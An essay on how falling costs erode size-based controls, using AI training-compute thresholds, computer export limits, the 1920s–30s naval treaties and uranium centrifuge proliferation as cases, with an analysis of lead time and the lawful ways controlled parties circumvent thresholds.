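# The spread of dangerous capabilities to cheaper systems, and the limits of controls on the largest ones

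## How capabilities get cheaper and what a size limit can do

During the 1990s the United States required a licence to export any computer above a set speed to certain countries, and it applied this limit to each machine separately. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, found in *Export Controls* (2000) that by December 2000 buyers in those countries could exceed the limit by linking many slower computers that needed no licence.

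A size-based control is a rule that applies only to systems above a stated size, cost or performance. The number at which it begins to apply is its threshold. Governments have set thresholds for the tonnage of warships, the range and payload of missiles, the speed of computers and, since 2023, the training compute of AI models. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). All of these rules face capability diffusion, the spread of an ability from the few actors who could first afford it to many others. The size of system needed for a given job tends to shrink, but a threshold stays the same until someone changes it.

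### Why regulators start with the largest systems

A handful of companies build the largest systems, in small numbers. *High Performance Computers* (2005), a chapter of the U.S. Department of Commerce's report on export controls, treated this as the condition for enforcement. Officials foresaw no particular trouble while the limits covered the most advanced computers, but they expected difficulty if the limits ever reached mass-market goods.

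Size is also easy to check. Heim and Koessler (2024) point out in *Training Compute Thresholds* that an AI developer can estimate training compute from the design before training starts, and the company renting out the computers can confirm the figure without looking inside the model. Tests of what a model can do come later, cost more and are easier to game. A high threshold is also fairer because it puts the paperwork on organisations that can afford it. Heim and Koessler estimate that a training run of 10^25 operations cost about $7 million and one of 10^26 about $70 million.

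The last reason is that new abilities, including dangerous ones, usually appear first in the most expensive systems. There are exceptions. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took about a thousandth of the training compute of GPT-3, a language model from the same period, and such specialised biological tools may carry risks of their own. Heim and Koessler accept that compute is a "very crude proxy" for risk. Compute correlates with a model's prediction error, which correlates with ability, which correlates with danger, and all three correlations are loose.

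### The access effect and the performance effect

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, offer a simple model of how the link between size and ability shifts over time. Their central quantity is compute efficiency: how much performance a given spending on training compute buys. It has two parts. Hardware converts money into operations, and algorithms convert operations into performance. If i is the investment, f_h the hardware conversion and f_a the algorithmic one, then performance is

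p = f_a(f_h(i)).

Both conversions improve with time, so the same i yields a higher p each year. Training a program to classify the photographs in ImageNet, a standard test collection, with 93% accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021.

On a graph of performance against investment, the whole curve shifts upward, which has two effects. A given level of performance costs less, so more actors can reach it (the access effect). A given budget also buys more performance, so the biggest spenders advance too (the performance effect). *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency* (Tucker, Anderljung and Dafoe, 2020) described both effects for training data, and Pilz and colleagues later extended them to compute.

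They illustrate it with a large investor, a mid-sized company and an individual, each with a fixed budget, and a "Capability X" that requires a certain level of performance. At first nobody can reach X. As efficiency improves, the large investor reaches it first, then the company, and eventually the individual. But the large investor benefits from the same improvements, so it may still have better capabilities than the others by the time X is common.

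The "may" depends on three assumptions: that budgets stay constant, that everyone benefits equally from new methods, and that each actor can use only the models it trains. The first two don't hold, which helps the leaders, because large AI companies have raised their spending much faster than others and now publish far less about their methods. The third can also fail, which helps everyone else, because if a developer publishes a model's trained parameters or someone steals them, others can use the model without paying to train it.

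Leaders also lose ground where extra performance stops mattering. Chess is a good example. A computer's defeat of Garry Kasparov was once a surprise, but Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, note that any budget smartphone can now beat a world champion. Chess programs may go on improving against each other indefinitely, and for the purpose of beating a human it makes no difference. They prove a general version: on any measure of performance with an upper bound, the gap between a fixed budget and an exponentially growing one eventually shrinks to nothing, while on unbounded measures it can last. (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, had argued for convergence more broadly; whether small AI models are in fact catching up is a separate, empirical matter.)

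I think the bounded case is often the relevant one for controls on dangerous technology, because much of the harm occurs once a system is good enough.

A rival's better system does not undo that harm unless the rival can use it for defence. Pilz and colleagues think this is plausible in computer security, where a stronger model could find vulnerabilities before a weaker one exploits them, but much less plausible in biology.

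Pilz and colleagues built their model for AI, and only part of it applies to weapons. Both effects apply, since better engines and electronics let a poor state achieve a given range or accuracy for less money and also give a rich state more for its money. Ceilings apply too, because a missile that already reaches its target gains little from flying further. But no single input is as closely related to a warship's general performance as compute is to a language model's. Weapons are also harder to copy, since a published AI model reaches everyone at once, whereas each additional centrifuge or missile needs materials, a factory and people who know how to run it.

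### Lead time

Lead time is the interval between a capability's first appearance above a threshold and its first appearance below it. Pilz and colleagues use the term "critical period" for a closely related interval, from the discovery of a dangerous capability to its spread among malicious actors, because governments can use that time to prepare defences.

A rough estimate needs three numbers. Let C be the present cost of the capability, T the threshold in the same unit, and r the factor by which the cost falls each year. After t years the cost is C/r^t. Setting this equal to T and taking logarithms gives

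t = ln(C/T) / ln(r).

Suppose a capability requires 100 units of compute, the threshold is 10 units, and the requirement halves every year. The requirement falls to 12.5 units after three years and 6.25 after four, reaching the threshold after ln(10)/ln(2), or about 3.3, years.

Because the relationship is logarithmic, regulators must lower the threshold a lot to gain much time. Halving it from 10 to 5 adds only one year. Cutting it from 10 to 1 adds 3.3 years, but the limit then covers every system between 1 and 10 from the first day.

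How fast a threshold erodes also depends on its unit. Heim and Koessler stress that cheaper chips lower the price of a training run but not the number of operations in it. A threshold in dollars therefore erodes as hardware and algorithms improve, while a threshold in operations erodes only as algorithms improve. The ImageNet figures imply an r of about 3.8 in dollars. For operations, *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites estimates of AI algorithmic progress from 3 to 60 times a year. At those rates, a capability that now requires ten times the threshold would reach it in about seven months to two years.

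The formula leaves out a good deal:

- Sudden jumps. A constant r is an average, and one new method can remove several years of lead time at a stroke.
- Skill. US House Select Committee's *High Performance Computers* observed that China could not realise the full potential of imported machines without system integration, application software, weapons test data and controlled production.
- Supply of parts. A few factories make virtually all high-end AI chips, so a buyer with enough money may still find nothing to buy.
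- A moving threshold. If the cost halves yearly while regulators raise the line by half each year, the 3.3 years shrink to 2.1. If they lower it at the same pace, the wait grows to 8.

Computer export limits rose. The US export-licensing bureau, BIS, expected single commercial chips rated above 2,000 MTOPS (millions of theoretical operations per second) to be available by late 1999 or early 2000, and saw inherent problems in controlling such commodity goods. It added that the security agencies had found no definitive line between militarily useful and useless levels of computing power.

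### How a size limit loses its grip

A limit can stop working in four ways without anyone breaking it.

As training gets cheaper, a capability can fall below a size limit that once covered it. GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million to train in 2020, and two years later a company called Mosaic claimed to match it for a tenth of the price. A rule that applied only to models costing $1 million or more to train would have covered GPT-3 but not Mosaic's model.

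Building to the limit means designing a system just under the threshold while keeping as much capability as possible. This can happen without any fall in costs, because designers can use the published threshold as a target. The H20, a chip Nvidia tailored for China, is the standard recent example. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026), it was the most powerful chip Chinese firms could legally obtain before Washington opened the way to the H200, which is an estimated six times as powerful.

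Aggregation, the method in the opening example, means combining many uncontrolled units to match one controlled system. It is also a problem for chip rules. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, suggests that US officials may have worried about Chinese companies training large models on greater numbers of weaker chips, each below the performance threshold. Lowering the threshold would have addressed that concern, but without other changes it would also have restricted consumer gaming chips. Barnett describes how a developer could do something similar with training, by splitting one large run across several computer clusters, each small enough to escape monitoring.

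Substitution means getting the same effect from a different kind of system that the rule does not cover. For example, a cheap drone may do the work of a missile. In AI, a developer can spend more on running a trained model (inference), letting it reason for longer, instead of training a larger one. *Small models, big threats* (2026) lists this among several techniques that move advanced abilities onto consumer devices.

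Smuggling a chip or hiding a plant breaks the rule outright, and the remedy is inspection and punishment. Better policing does nothing about the four lawful routes, which only a change in the rule can close. What counts as a violation depends on how the rule is drafted. Once it covers clusters as well as single machines, for example, combining smaller machines to exceed the limit is no longer lawful.

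### Three jobs for a threshold

How much this matters depends on what happens to a system above the threshold. Exceeding it can lead to scrutiny, a blocked purchase or a ban.

Heim and Koessler defend using training compute as an initial filter to identify models that need scrutiny. A developer whose model crosses the threshold would have to notify the regulator and test the model, and any further precautions would depend on the test results rather than the compute. Diffusion makes this filter inaccurate in both directions. Better algorithms allow dangerous models to be trained with compute below the threshold, which is a reason to lower it, but cheaper computing also brings start-ups and universities above it, which is a reason to raise it. A regulator can tolerate some of these errors, because a harmless model above the threshold only has to undergo some tests, and other criteria can be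 added to catch a dangerous model below it.

A size limit must meet more conditions when it is used to block purchases. *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy*, a study from the end of the twentieth century, set out three premises for computer export limits: some important military problem must require the fast machine, a country of concern must have the skill to pursue that problem, and the machine must have features that make control possible. The spread of computing power weakens the first and third premises. A buyer who can get the same performance elsewhere loses little from a refusal, while the seller loses the sale. For this reason, the Commerce Department's working rule in 2005 was to set the limit just above what such buyers could already get from non-American sources.

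Where that point lies is disputed. A Stanford University study concluded that controlling computers below 7,000 MTOPS would be too expensive and increasingly ineffective (GAO 1998). GAO replied that the study lacked evidence that the machines were uncontrollable and had not assessed what countries of concern could do with them. The second objection seems stronger, since denying a country a machine is worthwhile only if the machine would have made a difference. Denying a country AI chips can be worthwhile even if it only delays bounded capabilities, which is what Fogelson and colleagues expect if the country's own hardware and algorithms keep improving.

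A ban has the least room for error, because a single system below the threshold may defeat its purpose. Barnett, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley and wants governments to keep the option of halting AI development, argues that a ban on training above a threshold works only if advanced models require large, monitored clusters and models below the threshold remain harmless. Algorithmic progress undermines both conditions, so governments must lower the threshold and monitor ever smaller clusters. If one consumer graphics chip were ever enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model, control through compute would probably become infeasible. He would therefore also limit research itself, which is far more intrusive than counting chips. A ban also can't easily recover from a failure, because a model that takes 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train can run on a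 few, and inspectors can't readily prove that every copy is gone.

Rules about battleships, centrifuges and training runs have little in common on the surface, but the same questions apply to each:

- What did governments limit, at what line, and for which of the three jobs?
- How did the capability get cheaper?
- How did the controlled parties respond: by building to the limit, aggregation, substitution or plain violation?
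- How much time did the control buy? This is not the same as the lead time, because some delay would have occurred without any rule. The time bought is the difference between when the capability spread and when it would have spread anyway, and nobody observes the second date.
- What replaced the control when it no longer held?

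## The naval treaties of 1922 and 1930: limiting battleships

By 1921 the United States, Britain and Japan were building or planning battleships and battlecruisers bigger than the ones they would replace. A battlecruiser had a battleship's heavy guns but less armour, which made it faster. Diplomats called both types capital ships. American plans would have produced a fleet of 50 modern battleships, Japan had authorised eight battleships and eight battlecruisers, and Britain wanted four of each, with more battleships to follow. But Congress disapproved of the latest American expansion plan, and Britain was cutting its budget in a recession.

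The five main naval powers, the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy, met in Washington in November 1921. They dealt with capital ships first because these cost the most and admirals judged a navy by them. *On the General Board of the Navy, Admiral Hilary Jones* (Braisted, 1991) describes how the General Board, the US Navy's council of senior officers, considered capital ships the ultimate measure of naval power and asked for ceilings of 1,000,000 tons each for the United States and Britain and 600,000 for Japan. Secretary of State Charles Evans Hughes overrode the board and proposed that everyone stop building immediately, with ceilings about half as high.

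Hughes also tried to limit smaller warships in the same proportions but failed. Britain had an empire's shipping to protect and asked for 450,000 tons of cruisers, against 300,000 for the United States and 250,000 for Japan. France demanded 90,000 tons of submarines, which Britain wanted to abolish. The delegates settled neither dispute. They capped the size of each smaller surface ship but did not limit the number of cruisers, destroyers or submarines.

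### The terms

On 6 February 1922, the five powers signed the *Treaty Between the United States of America, the British Empire, France, Italy* (Foreign Relations of the United States, 1922). It lists by name every capital ship that each navy could keep. The three largest navies had to scrap the rest, a total of 70 existing or planned ships. With a few exceptions, no navy could start building a new capital ship for ten years. After that, a navy could replace a ship once it was 20 years old, but no new ship could exceed 35,000 tons or carry a gun with a bore wider than 16 inches.

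| Power | Capital ships, total tons | The same in 35,000-ton ships | Aircraft carriers, total tons |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| United States | 525,000 | 15 | 135,000 |
| British Empire | 525,000 | 15 | 135,000 |
| Japan | 315,000 | 9 | 81,000 |
| France | 175,000 | 5 | 60,000 |
| Italy | 175,000 | 5 | 60,000 |

These totals gave the three largest navies a 5:5:3 ratio, which Japanese officers came to resent. A carrier could weigh up to 27,000 tons and carry 8-inch guns, but each power could also have two carriers of up to 33,000 tons, which it could convert from capital ships otherwise due for scrapping.

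Every other warship had to stay within 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns. These limits roughly matched the British Hawkins class, which Britain wanted to keep, according to *Treaty Cruiser*, a reference article on the GlobalSecurity site. They also suited American plans for the Pacific, and the delegates adopted them with little debate.

The treaty had two thresholds. It banned new ships above 35,000 tons and rationed those between 10,000 and 35,000 tons, because any new warship over 10,000 tons that was not a carrier counted as a capital ship. A navy could build as many ships below 10,000 tons as it could pay for.

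### The treaty cruiser

Cruisers scouted for the battle fleet and attacked or protected merchant shipping. After the First World War most navies were building light cruisers with 6-inch guns. Once the treaty took effect, navies all wanted the largest cruiser it allowed and built to that limit, as Nvidia later did with its H20 chip under US export controls.

The best contemporary account is an article in the 1931 volume of *Proceedings*, the journal of the U.S. Naval Institute. The article calls the 10,000-ton, 8-inch cruiser "a type no navy could subsequently afford to be without", although the war had given European navies no reason to want it. Navies felt they needed these cruisers because the ships were the most powerful in their class and other navies had them.

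By 1927, according to Braisted, the British Empire had 13 large cruisers under construction and Japan had eight building or projected. The United States had laid down only two, but by February 1929 it had built, begun or authorised 23. In April 1930 the minister for the Royal Navy told Parliament that Britain had 15 and Japan 12, according to Hansard (1930), the official record of debates. Hansard also records the figures he gave three months later for smaller cruisers, those with guns of 6.1 inches or less. Since 1918 Japan had laid down 13, the United States eight, France and Italy four each, and Britain none, although British delegates argued during these years that their country needed many small cruisers.

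Designers made room for the guns and the speed mostly by reducing armour. The two Pensacola-class ships, the first American treaty cruisers, carried ten 8-inch guns at 32.5 knots, with turret armour no thicker than 2.5 inches. They weighed about 9,100 tons, some 900 tons under the treaty limit. Captain Van Keuren, a naval constructor advising the American delegation in 1930, criticized the 8-inch cruiser as "an artificial type" that broke the rules of good design. The *Proceedings* article described it as too slow to catch the fastest light cruisers and too weak to survive near battleships.

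Even the 8-inch gun's advantage over the 6-inch gun was doubtful. The same author estimated that a 6-inch gun could fire two to three times as many shots a minute. Admiral Hilary Jones, the US Navy's chief authority on arms limitation, championed the 8-inch cruiser but valued a 6-inch gun at 0.96 of an 8-inch one.

The size was easier to justify, at least for the Americans. Britain had bases along the main trade routes and could manage with cruisers of 6,500 tons. The United States had no such network and needed ships of 9,000 tons or more to carry enough fuel. American cruisers might therefore have grown close to 10,000 tons even without a treaty, so the British programme is the clearer example of building to the treaty limit.

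The Treaty of Versailles limited Germany's armoured ships to 10,000 tons, and German designers put 11-inch guns on the nominally 10,000-ton *Deutschland*. The *Proceedings* article described it as what might be the only ship short of a battlecruiser that could counter the treaty cruiser.

### Destroyers, submarines and carriers

The treaty cruiser was large enough to be worth a torpedo, so navies had reason to build bigger and faster destroyers. The *Proceedings* author expected destroyers of 1,800 tons and 40 knots. Carriers would need 8-inch guns or heavy escorts because most of them could neither outrun nor outshoot a treaty cruiser. The author concluded that a treaty meant to save money had raised naval spending "all along the line".

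Submarines are weaker evidence that the arms race moved to other ships. The 1922 treaty set no limit on their numbers, and France built one of 2,880 tons with 8-inch guns, the same calibre as a treaty cruiser's. But France had demanded a large submarine fleet before the treaty was signed, so the limit on battleships can't have created that demand. According to the *Proceedings* article, submarines were also losing value in fleet actions as surface ships got faster.

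The 1922 treaty itself encouraged navies to build aircraft carriers by letting them convert unfinished warships they would otherwise have had to scrap. The American *Lexington* and *Saratoga* and the Japanese *Akagi* all began as battlecruisers. Each navy got very large carriers for the cost of finishing hulls it had already started, although the ships still counted toward its limit on total carrier tonnage.

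Small carriers did not count toward the treaty's limits at first because it defined a carrier as a ship of more than 10,000 tons. Japan designed the *Ryūjō* to be lighter than that. The ship proved too small to be fully capable, and Japan later enlarged it beyond 10,000 tons.

In the 1920s few people could have known that aircraft would take over the battleship's main role. The 1931 *Proceedings* article still described the carrier as easy prey for cruisers in bad flying weather. In December 1941, aircraft from Japanese carriers, including the *Akagi*, sank or damaged all eight American battleships at Pearl Harbor. Three days later, land-based Japanese bombers sank the *Prince of Wales* and the *Repulse* off Malaya. The 1922 treaty had let Britain keep the *Repulse*, and no naval treaty had limited land-based bombers. Carriers now decided fleet battles, though battleships still escorted them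 and shelled coasts for the rest of the war.

Aircraft would have improved without any treaty. The treaty sped up the shift from guns to aircraft by giving navies a few big carriers earlier than they would probably have paid for them, but its limits on carriers also slowed the shift by holding down their number.

### Weighing the ships

All of these limits depended on weight. A floating ship displaces its own weight of water, and navies had measured this displacement in different ways. The treaty defined a common measure, standard displacement, as the weight of a completed ship, fully manned and ready for sea, with ammunition, provisions and stores but without fuel or reserve feed water (spare water for the boilers). *Treaty Cruiser* explains that leaving out fuel and feed water kept the rule from penalising Britain and the United States, whose ships had to steam long distances.

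Standard displacement also excluded a lot of a ship's weight. A Pensacola-class cruiser weighed about 11,500 tons fully loaded, some 2,400 more than its standard displacement. British designers used the exemption to help protect the two Nelson-class battleships against torpedoes. Water in the side compartments helps absorb a torpedo's blast, and because the boilers could also use that water, it was classed as reserve feed water and did not count toward the ship's treaty tonnage.

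The Americans stretched the rules further with *Lexington* and *Saratoga*, which exceeded the 33,000 tons allowed for conversions. The treaty let navies add up to 3,000 tons of protection against air and submarine attack when they rebuilt an old ship. Only the United States argued that its conversions were rebuilt ships and could therefore weigh up to 36,000 tons.

The Italian navy declared that two classes of its ships were within the treaty limits when they were not. Its Zara-class cruisers, built around 1930, weighed well over 11,000 tons against a limit of 10,000. Its Littorio-class battleships of the mid-1930s exceeded 40,000 tons against a limit of 35,000.

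The treaty gave the other powers little chance of catching this, because it provided for no inspectors. Each government had to report the displacement, length, width and draught of its new capital ships and carriers. These figures allowed only a rough check on displacement, since two hulls with the same length, width and draught can have different shapes underwater. The 1922 treaty did not require a power to report its own cruisers. The 1930 treaty did, but it also relied on the builder's word.

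A larger discrepancy was legal, because the treaty allowed ships already completed to keep their national ratings. In 1927 the British disclosed that they had listed their capital ships in "legend" tons, their own older measure, and that the fleet came to about 604,000 standard tons instead of the 580,450 in the treaty. Braisted says this brought the real ratio closer to 6:5:3 than to 5:5:3. For five years the Americans had wrongly believed they had parity with Britain.

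### Geneva, London and the end of the limits

Britain, the United States and Japan met at Geneva in June 1927 to extend the limits to cruisers, destroyers and submarines. The Americans proposed 250,000 to 300,000 tons of cruisers each for themselves and Britain. The British wanted 70 to 75 cruisers, about 600,000 tons by Admiral Jones's reckoning, and strict limits on those with 8-inch guns. Each side suspected the other of trying to restrict ships it didn't need itself. The conference broke up on 4 August without agreement.

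Britain responded to the failure by postponing two of the three cruisers it had planned for that year (Hansard, 1927). The United States expanded its programme to the 23 heavy cruisers mentioned above.

Negotiators then tried to replace tonnage with a "yardstick" that would have converted each cruiser into equivalent tons according to its weight, age and guns. If the factors are multiplied, a new 7,500-ton cruiser with 6-inch guns counts for 7,200 tons on Jones's figure of 0.96. Jones believed a cruiser kept 60% of its value at 20 years old, which would make this one count for 4,320 tons. The General Board believed it kept 50%, which would make it 3,600. The board objected that such values were subjective. The American side kept its own values secret from the British, and according to Secretary of State Henry Stimson, Jones himself once dismissed the yardstick as camouflage. It did get the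 two governments talking again, and by September 1929 their positions differed by only a few heavy cruisers.

The British had meanwhile come down to 50 cruisers. Prime Minister Ramsay MacDonald justified this to Parliament partly by citing the Pact of Paris, in which most nations had renounced war, and said the government could look forward to a period without armed conflict (Hansard, February 1930).

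The five powers signed a new treaty in London on 22 April 1930. The reference site NavWeaps reproduces it as *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*. It extended the pause in battleship building to the end of 1936, with exceptions for France and Italy, and closed the *Ryūjō* loophole by defining a carrier by its purpose, "whatever its displacement". Britain, the United States and Japan also accepted totals for the types that Washington had left open:

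| Type | United States, tons | British Commonwealth, tons | Japan, tons | Japan's share of the US figure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cruisers with guns over 6.1 inches | 180,000 (18 ships) | 146,800 (15 ships) | 108,400 (12 ships) | 60% |
| Other cruisers | 143,500 | 192,200 | 100,450 | 70% |
| Destroyers | 150,000 | 150,000 | 105,500 | 70% |
| Submarines | 52,700 | 52,700 | 52,700 | 100% |

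The 1930 treaty largely abandoned the old 5:3 ratio between the United States and Japan, except for capital ships and carriers. Admiral William Pratt, the senior American adviser, accepted this because he doubted that Congress would pay for enough ships to reach 5:3 by 1936 anyway. Braisted thinks the Americans benefited more, since Japan was ahead in completed cruisers and had to stop building while the United States caught up.

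France and Italy stayed outside these totals. The drafters knew this was a serious gap, so they allowed any of the three powers to exceed its limits if an outsider's shipbuilding threatened it, and the other two to follow in proportion.

The agreement collapsed for political reasons. Many Japanese officers saw the ratio as an insult, and on 29 December 1934 Japan gave the two years' notice required to leave the Washington treaty. In 1935 Britain signed a naval agreement with Germany that set aside the Versailles limits. France laid down the battleship *Richelieu* the same year, which took its new construction over the 70,000 tons it was allowed. When Britain protested, France pointed to the Anglo-German agreement.

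Another London treaty followed in 1936. It kept the 35,000-ton limit and lowered the maximum gun size to 14 inches. Under the same article, the gun limit would return to 16 inches if any of the five Washington powers failed to join by April 1937 (treaty text, National Library of New Zealand; Naval Gazing, a naval-history site, 2019). New cruisers could not exceed 8,000 tons or carry 8-inch guns, which would have ended the construction of treaty cruisers. Japan and Italy stayed out, and the other limits had escape clauses.

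### Did the treaties work?

The argument that the treaties only shifted the arms race to other ships rests on cruisers. Navies that could not build battleships competed in cruisers, the largest ships still open to them, and spent money on a design that many of their own experts disliked.

Judging by tonnage, the 1922 treaty appears to have prevented much more construction than it diverted to cruisers. In 1921 the General Board's ceilings for the three largest navies added up to 2.6 million tons of capital ships. The treaty allowed 1.365 million, a difference of 1.235 million. The heavy cruisers that the 1930 treaty allowed the same three navies came to 435,200 tons, or about 35% of that difference. The comparison is rough because the board's figures were what it wanted, which Congress might never have funded, and a ton of cruiser did not cost the same as a ton of battleship. Navies would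 also have built some large cruisers in any case, so the 1922 treaty did not cause all of the 435,200 tons.

The balance between the battle fleets also held up fairly well. StrategyPage's *An Overlooked Angle on the Naval Arms Limitation Treaties* puts the American fleet's firepower in the early 1930s, measured by the weight of shells its guns could fire, at 110% of Britain's and about 173% of Japan's, close to the 167% implied by the treaty ratio of 5:3 between the US and Japan. These figures cast doubt on the complaint that the treaties crippled the US Navy.

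The pause in battleship building nominally lasted about 15 years for the three largest navies, but tight budgets would have slowed the race for part of that time, so it is hard to say how much of the delay the treaties caused. The *Proceedings* article said in 1931 that the big battleship was finished and that nobody thought of building more. Within five years France and Italy were building them again, and the other powers followed once the limits lapsed. Navies had evidently not lost interest in battleships, which is some reason to credit the treaties with a good part of the delay.

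Braisted attributes the end of the treaty system to "the political storms leading to World War II". That seems right for the battleship limits. Japan left because it objected to its place in the ratio, and no cruiser or submarine could yet do a battleship's job. Admiral Isoroku Yamamoto, who later planned the attack on Pearl Harbor, had argued for staying in the system. He had seen Detroit's car factories and believed that without a treaty the United States would outbuild Japan by far more than five to three.

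## Uranium enrichment: from giant plants to centrifuge halls

No treaty limited the size of uranium enrichment plants the way the naval treaties limited tonnage. In the first years of the nuclear age nobody saw a need, because the only plants that worked were enormous. Krass, in *Uranium enrichment and nuclear weapon proliferation*, recalls that people then assumed only the wealthiest industrial countries could afford one. Cost limited who could enrich uranium until engineers developed a much smaller machine that did the same job.

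Natural uranium is a mixture of isotopes, forms of the element that differ slightly in weight. Uranium-235, the isotope used in bombs, makes up less than 1% of it. Enrichment raises that share to a few percent for most power reactors and to about 90% for weapons. The isotopes are chemically identical, so a plant has to separate them by weight, which is slow. Wood, Glaser and Kemp (2008), in *The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation*, call making weapons-grade material the most difficult step in building a nuclear weapon. Plutonium offers a second route, but it requires a reactor, which is hard to hide because of the heat it gives off.

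### Two kinds of plant

During the Second World War, the United States enriched uranium by gaseous diffusion at K-25, a plant in Oak Ridge, Tennessee. *Inside K-25* (Wellerstein, 2013) reports that the plant was the most expensive part of the Manhattan Project and cost about a quarter more than the entire Hanford site, which made plutonium. In 1957, the Soviet Union opened the first large plant using gas centrifuges, which separate the isotopes by spinning.

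R. Scott Kemp, a nuclear engineer at MIT and former State Department adviser, compared the two methods at the start of *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (2014), an article in the journal *International Security*. Milan (2025), in *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons*, quotes the passage, which supplies these figures:

| | Oak Ridge diffusion plant, 1945 | Centrifuge plant for one bomb a year |
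| --- | --- | --- |
| Workforce | about 12,000 at the wartime peak | a handful of engineers, a few dozen technicians |
| Floor area | 44 acres under one roof | a high-school cafeteria |
| Electricity | nearly three times Detroit's consumption | one diesel generator |

In 2014, Kemp estimated that the small plant could cost as little as $20 million. The two plants also differ in output, so only part of the difference in the table is due to the centrifuge. Wood and colleagues give a comparison that depends less on plant size. Diffusion needs about 10,000 watts per square metre of floor and centrifuges about 160, a ratio of roughly 60 to 1. These figures don't measure power per unit of enrichment work, but power per unit of floor area is the relevant measure for detecting a plant's heat by satellite.

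### Finding a plant

A centrifuge plant uses 160 watts per square metre, about the same as an average food-service business, and can look like any other industrial building from outside. In 1960 John McCone, chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, warned that such a plant "could be simply housed", would need relatively little power and would have no effects that easily revealed it.

Kemp quotes McCone's warning in a chapter of Sokolski's *Moving Beyond Pretense* (US Army War College, 2014), and the record he describes supports it. American intelligence watched the Soviet weapons programme more closely than almost anything else, yet routinely judged that the Soviets had no centrifuges. The United States learned of the plants when Russia disclosed them, about 34 years after the first one opened. China began work on centrifuges in 1961, but in an estimate written after its 1964 bomb test,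 American analysts stated with conviction that it had none. Iraq's programme was discovered only after the 1991 war, and Libya's went unnoticed for about 16 years.

Iran is a partial exception. Newspaper reports suggest that foreign intelligence services knew of its programme by January 1991, within six years of its start, but the public did not learn of it until 2002.

### Kemp's case against relying on export controls

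Most policy against the spread of nuclear weapons tries to restrict supply. Kemp argues that this cannot stop a determined state from developing basic centrifuges, because such a state does not need to buy much. The information is public. Between 1958 and 1960 the United States released reports on a design derived from the Soviet one. It then asked every Western research programme to classify its work, and they complied, but within a decade nine countries had successful centrifuges. A basic machine also needs few, if any, of the goods on export-control lists. Governments can also use "catch-all" rules to block the sale of any ordinary item that might help a weapons programme, but officials can apply these only once they know the programme exists.

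In Kemp's account, the centrifuge hardly changed after the 1960s. Nextgov's *Expert* (2014) quotes him as saying that weapons technologies "have remained static" while states have become more capable. The cost of enrichment fell sharply once, with the move from diffusion to centrifuges. After that, access widened mainly because ordinary countries learned to make what had once been state of the art. Kemp dates the end of the technical barrier to the 1970s and 1980s, at least a dozen years after the first Soviet plant.

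His evidence is a survey of 20 countries that acquired centrifuges. Seventeen began with small, simple machines, and 14 brought them to a level suitable for weapons without foreign help. (Peter Jenkins, a former British ambassador to the International Atomic Energy Agency, counts 13 in *Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation*, his review of the article.) The independent programmes with known dates took an average of 25 months, give or take 11, to develop a machine ready for mass production. The early British and American teams never had more than 15 technical staff and finished in about 15 months. Australia's team never had more than six people and took almost six years, the slowest on record.

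These numbers support a narrower claim than "nearly any country". The survey covers only countries that succeeded, so it cannot show how likely a country starting now is to succeed. Several of them, such as Britain, Japan and Sweden, were already advanced industrial states. The 25 months also exclude the time needed to build a plant, enrich uranium and make a weapon. Kemp regards mass production as a larger task than the research but technically easier. That is plausible for a country with competent factories and managers, but less so for one without them.

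### What the critics can say

The states that most worried Washington were much slower than Kemp's average. Iran received its first centrifuge blueprints and parts in 1987 but did not begin testing a complete cascade, a linked group of machines, until April 2006. Libya gave up before reaching that stage. Kemp concedes in MIT News' *3 Questions* that Libya, and possibly Iraq, lacked the institutions to run a research programme, and that technology barriers can make such weaknesses worse. This matters because badly run dictatorships are among the states that governments most want to delay.

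Others doubt that independent development is the normal route. An event that Carnegie (2010) hosted with Matthew Kroenig and David Albright, who had both written books on the nuclear trade, started from the premise that aspiring nuclear powers rarely develop programmes without help from other states, companies or smugglers. Kemp's article, published four years later, is partly a response to this view. He agrees that many programmes received help but denies that most needed it.

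As Jenkins reports, Kemp also accepts that controls make the work harder. They force a state to develop its own machines and solve its own problems, and they can keep it from building high-performance machines. Western governments used early knowledge of the Pakistani and Iranian programmes to obstruct their purchases, which delayed both programmes but did not reverse them. Jenkins also points out that few states tried. By his count in 2014, only nine members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which most countries have renounced nuclear weapons, had come under suspicion of secret nuclear work after joining, and most of those stopped well short of a bomb. This supports the critics only a little, because Jenkins attributes the restraint more to the states' own security interests than to any shortage of equipment.

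The disagreement is therefore mostly about the value of delay. A control that adds five years is worth having if diplomats use that time, but Kemp complains that governments have treated controls as a substitute for diplomacy. He would put more effort into addressing the security threats and desire for status that lead states to want nuclear weapons.

### The Khan network

Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, worked in the Netherlands for a contractor to Urenco, an enrichment company set up by Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands. In 1974, the year India exploded its first nuclear device, he gained access to classified centrifuge designs, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Tracking the technology*. He left for Pakistan in 1975, the year a Dutch government investigation began. He used the designs and his European business contacts to build the plant that produced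 the material for Pakistan's first bomb.

A. Q. Khan's network then sold blueprints and old Pakistani parts to Iran and Libya, and later dealt with North Korea. It also approached Iraq, but the Iraqis feared a sting operation and declined.

In 2008 Wood and colleagues described the centrifuge as spreading in a chain from the Netherlands to Pakistan and then to Khan's customers. Kemp, a co-author, later came to think that people exaggerate the black market's importance. His chapter in Sokolski's volume notes that Pakistan, Iran and Libya all had programmes before they received outside help. The design Khan stole was advanced and difficult to make, and its documents were incomplete. Kemp thinks the design probably slowed Pakistan down, and Khan then passed the same problems on to his buyers. In his view, foreign help clearly sped up only the Iraqi and South African programmes, and that help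 came from experienced German engineers, not from Khan.

Buying from Khan also exposed his customers, because intelligence agencies were watching him. US knowledge of Libya's programme was disproportionately about its purchases, with almost none about its work at home. Britain and the United States persuaded Libya to dismantle the programme and shipped most of the equipment to America.

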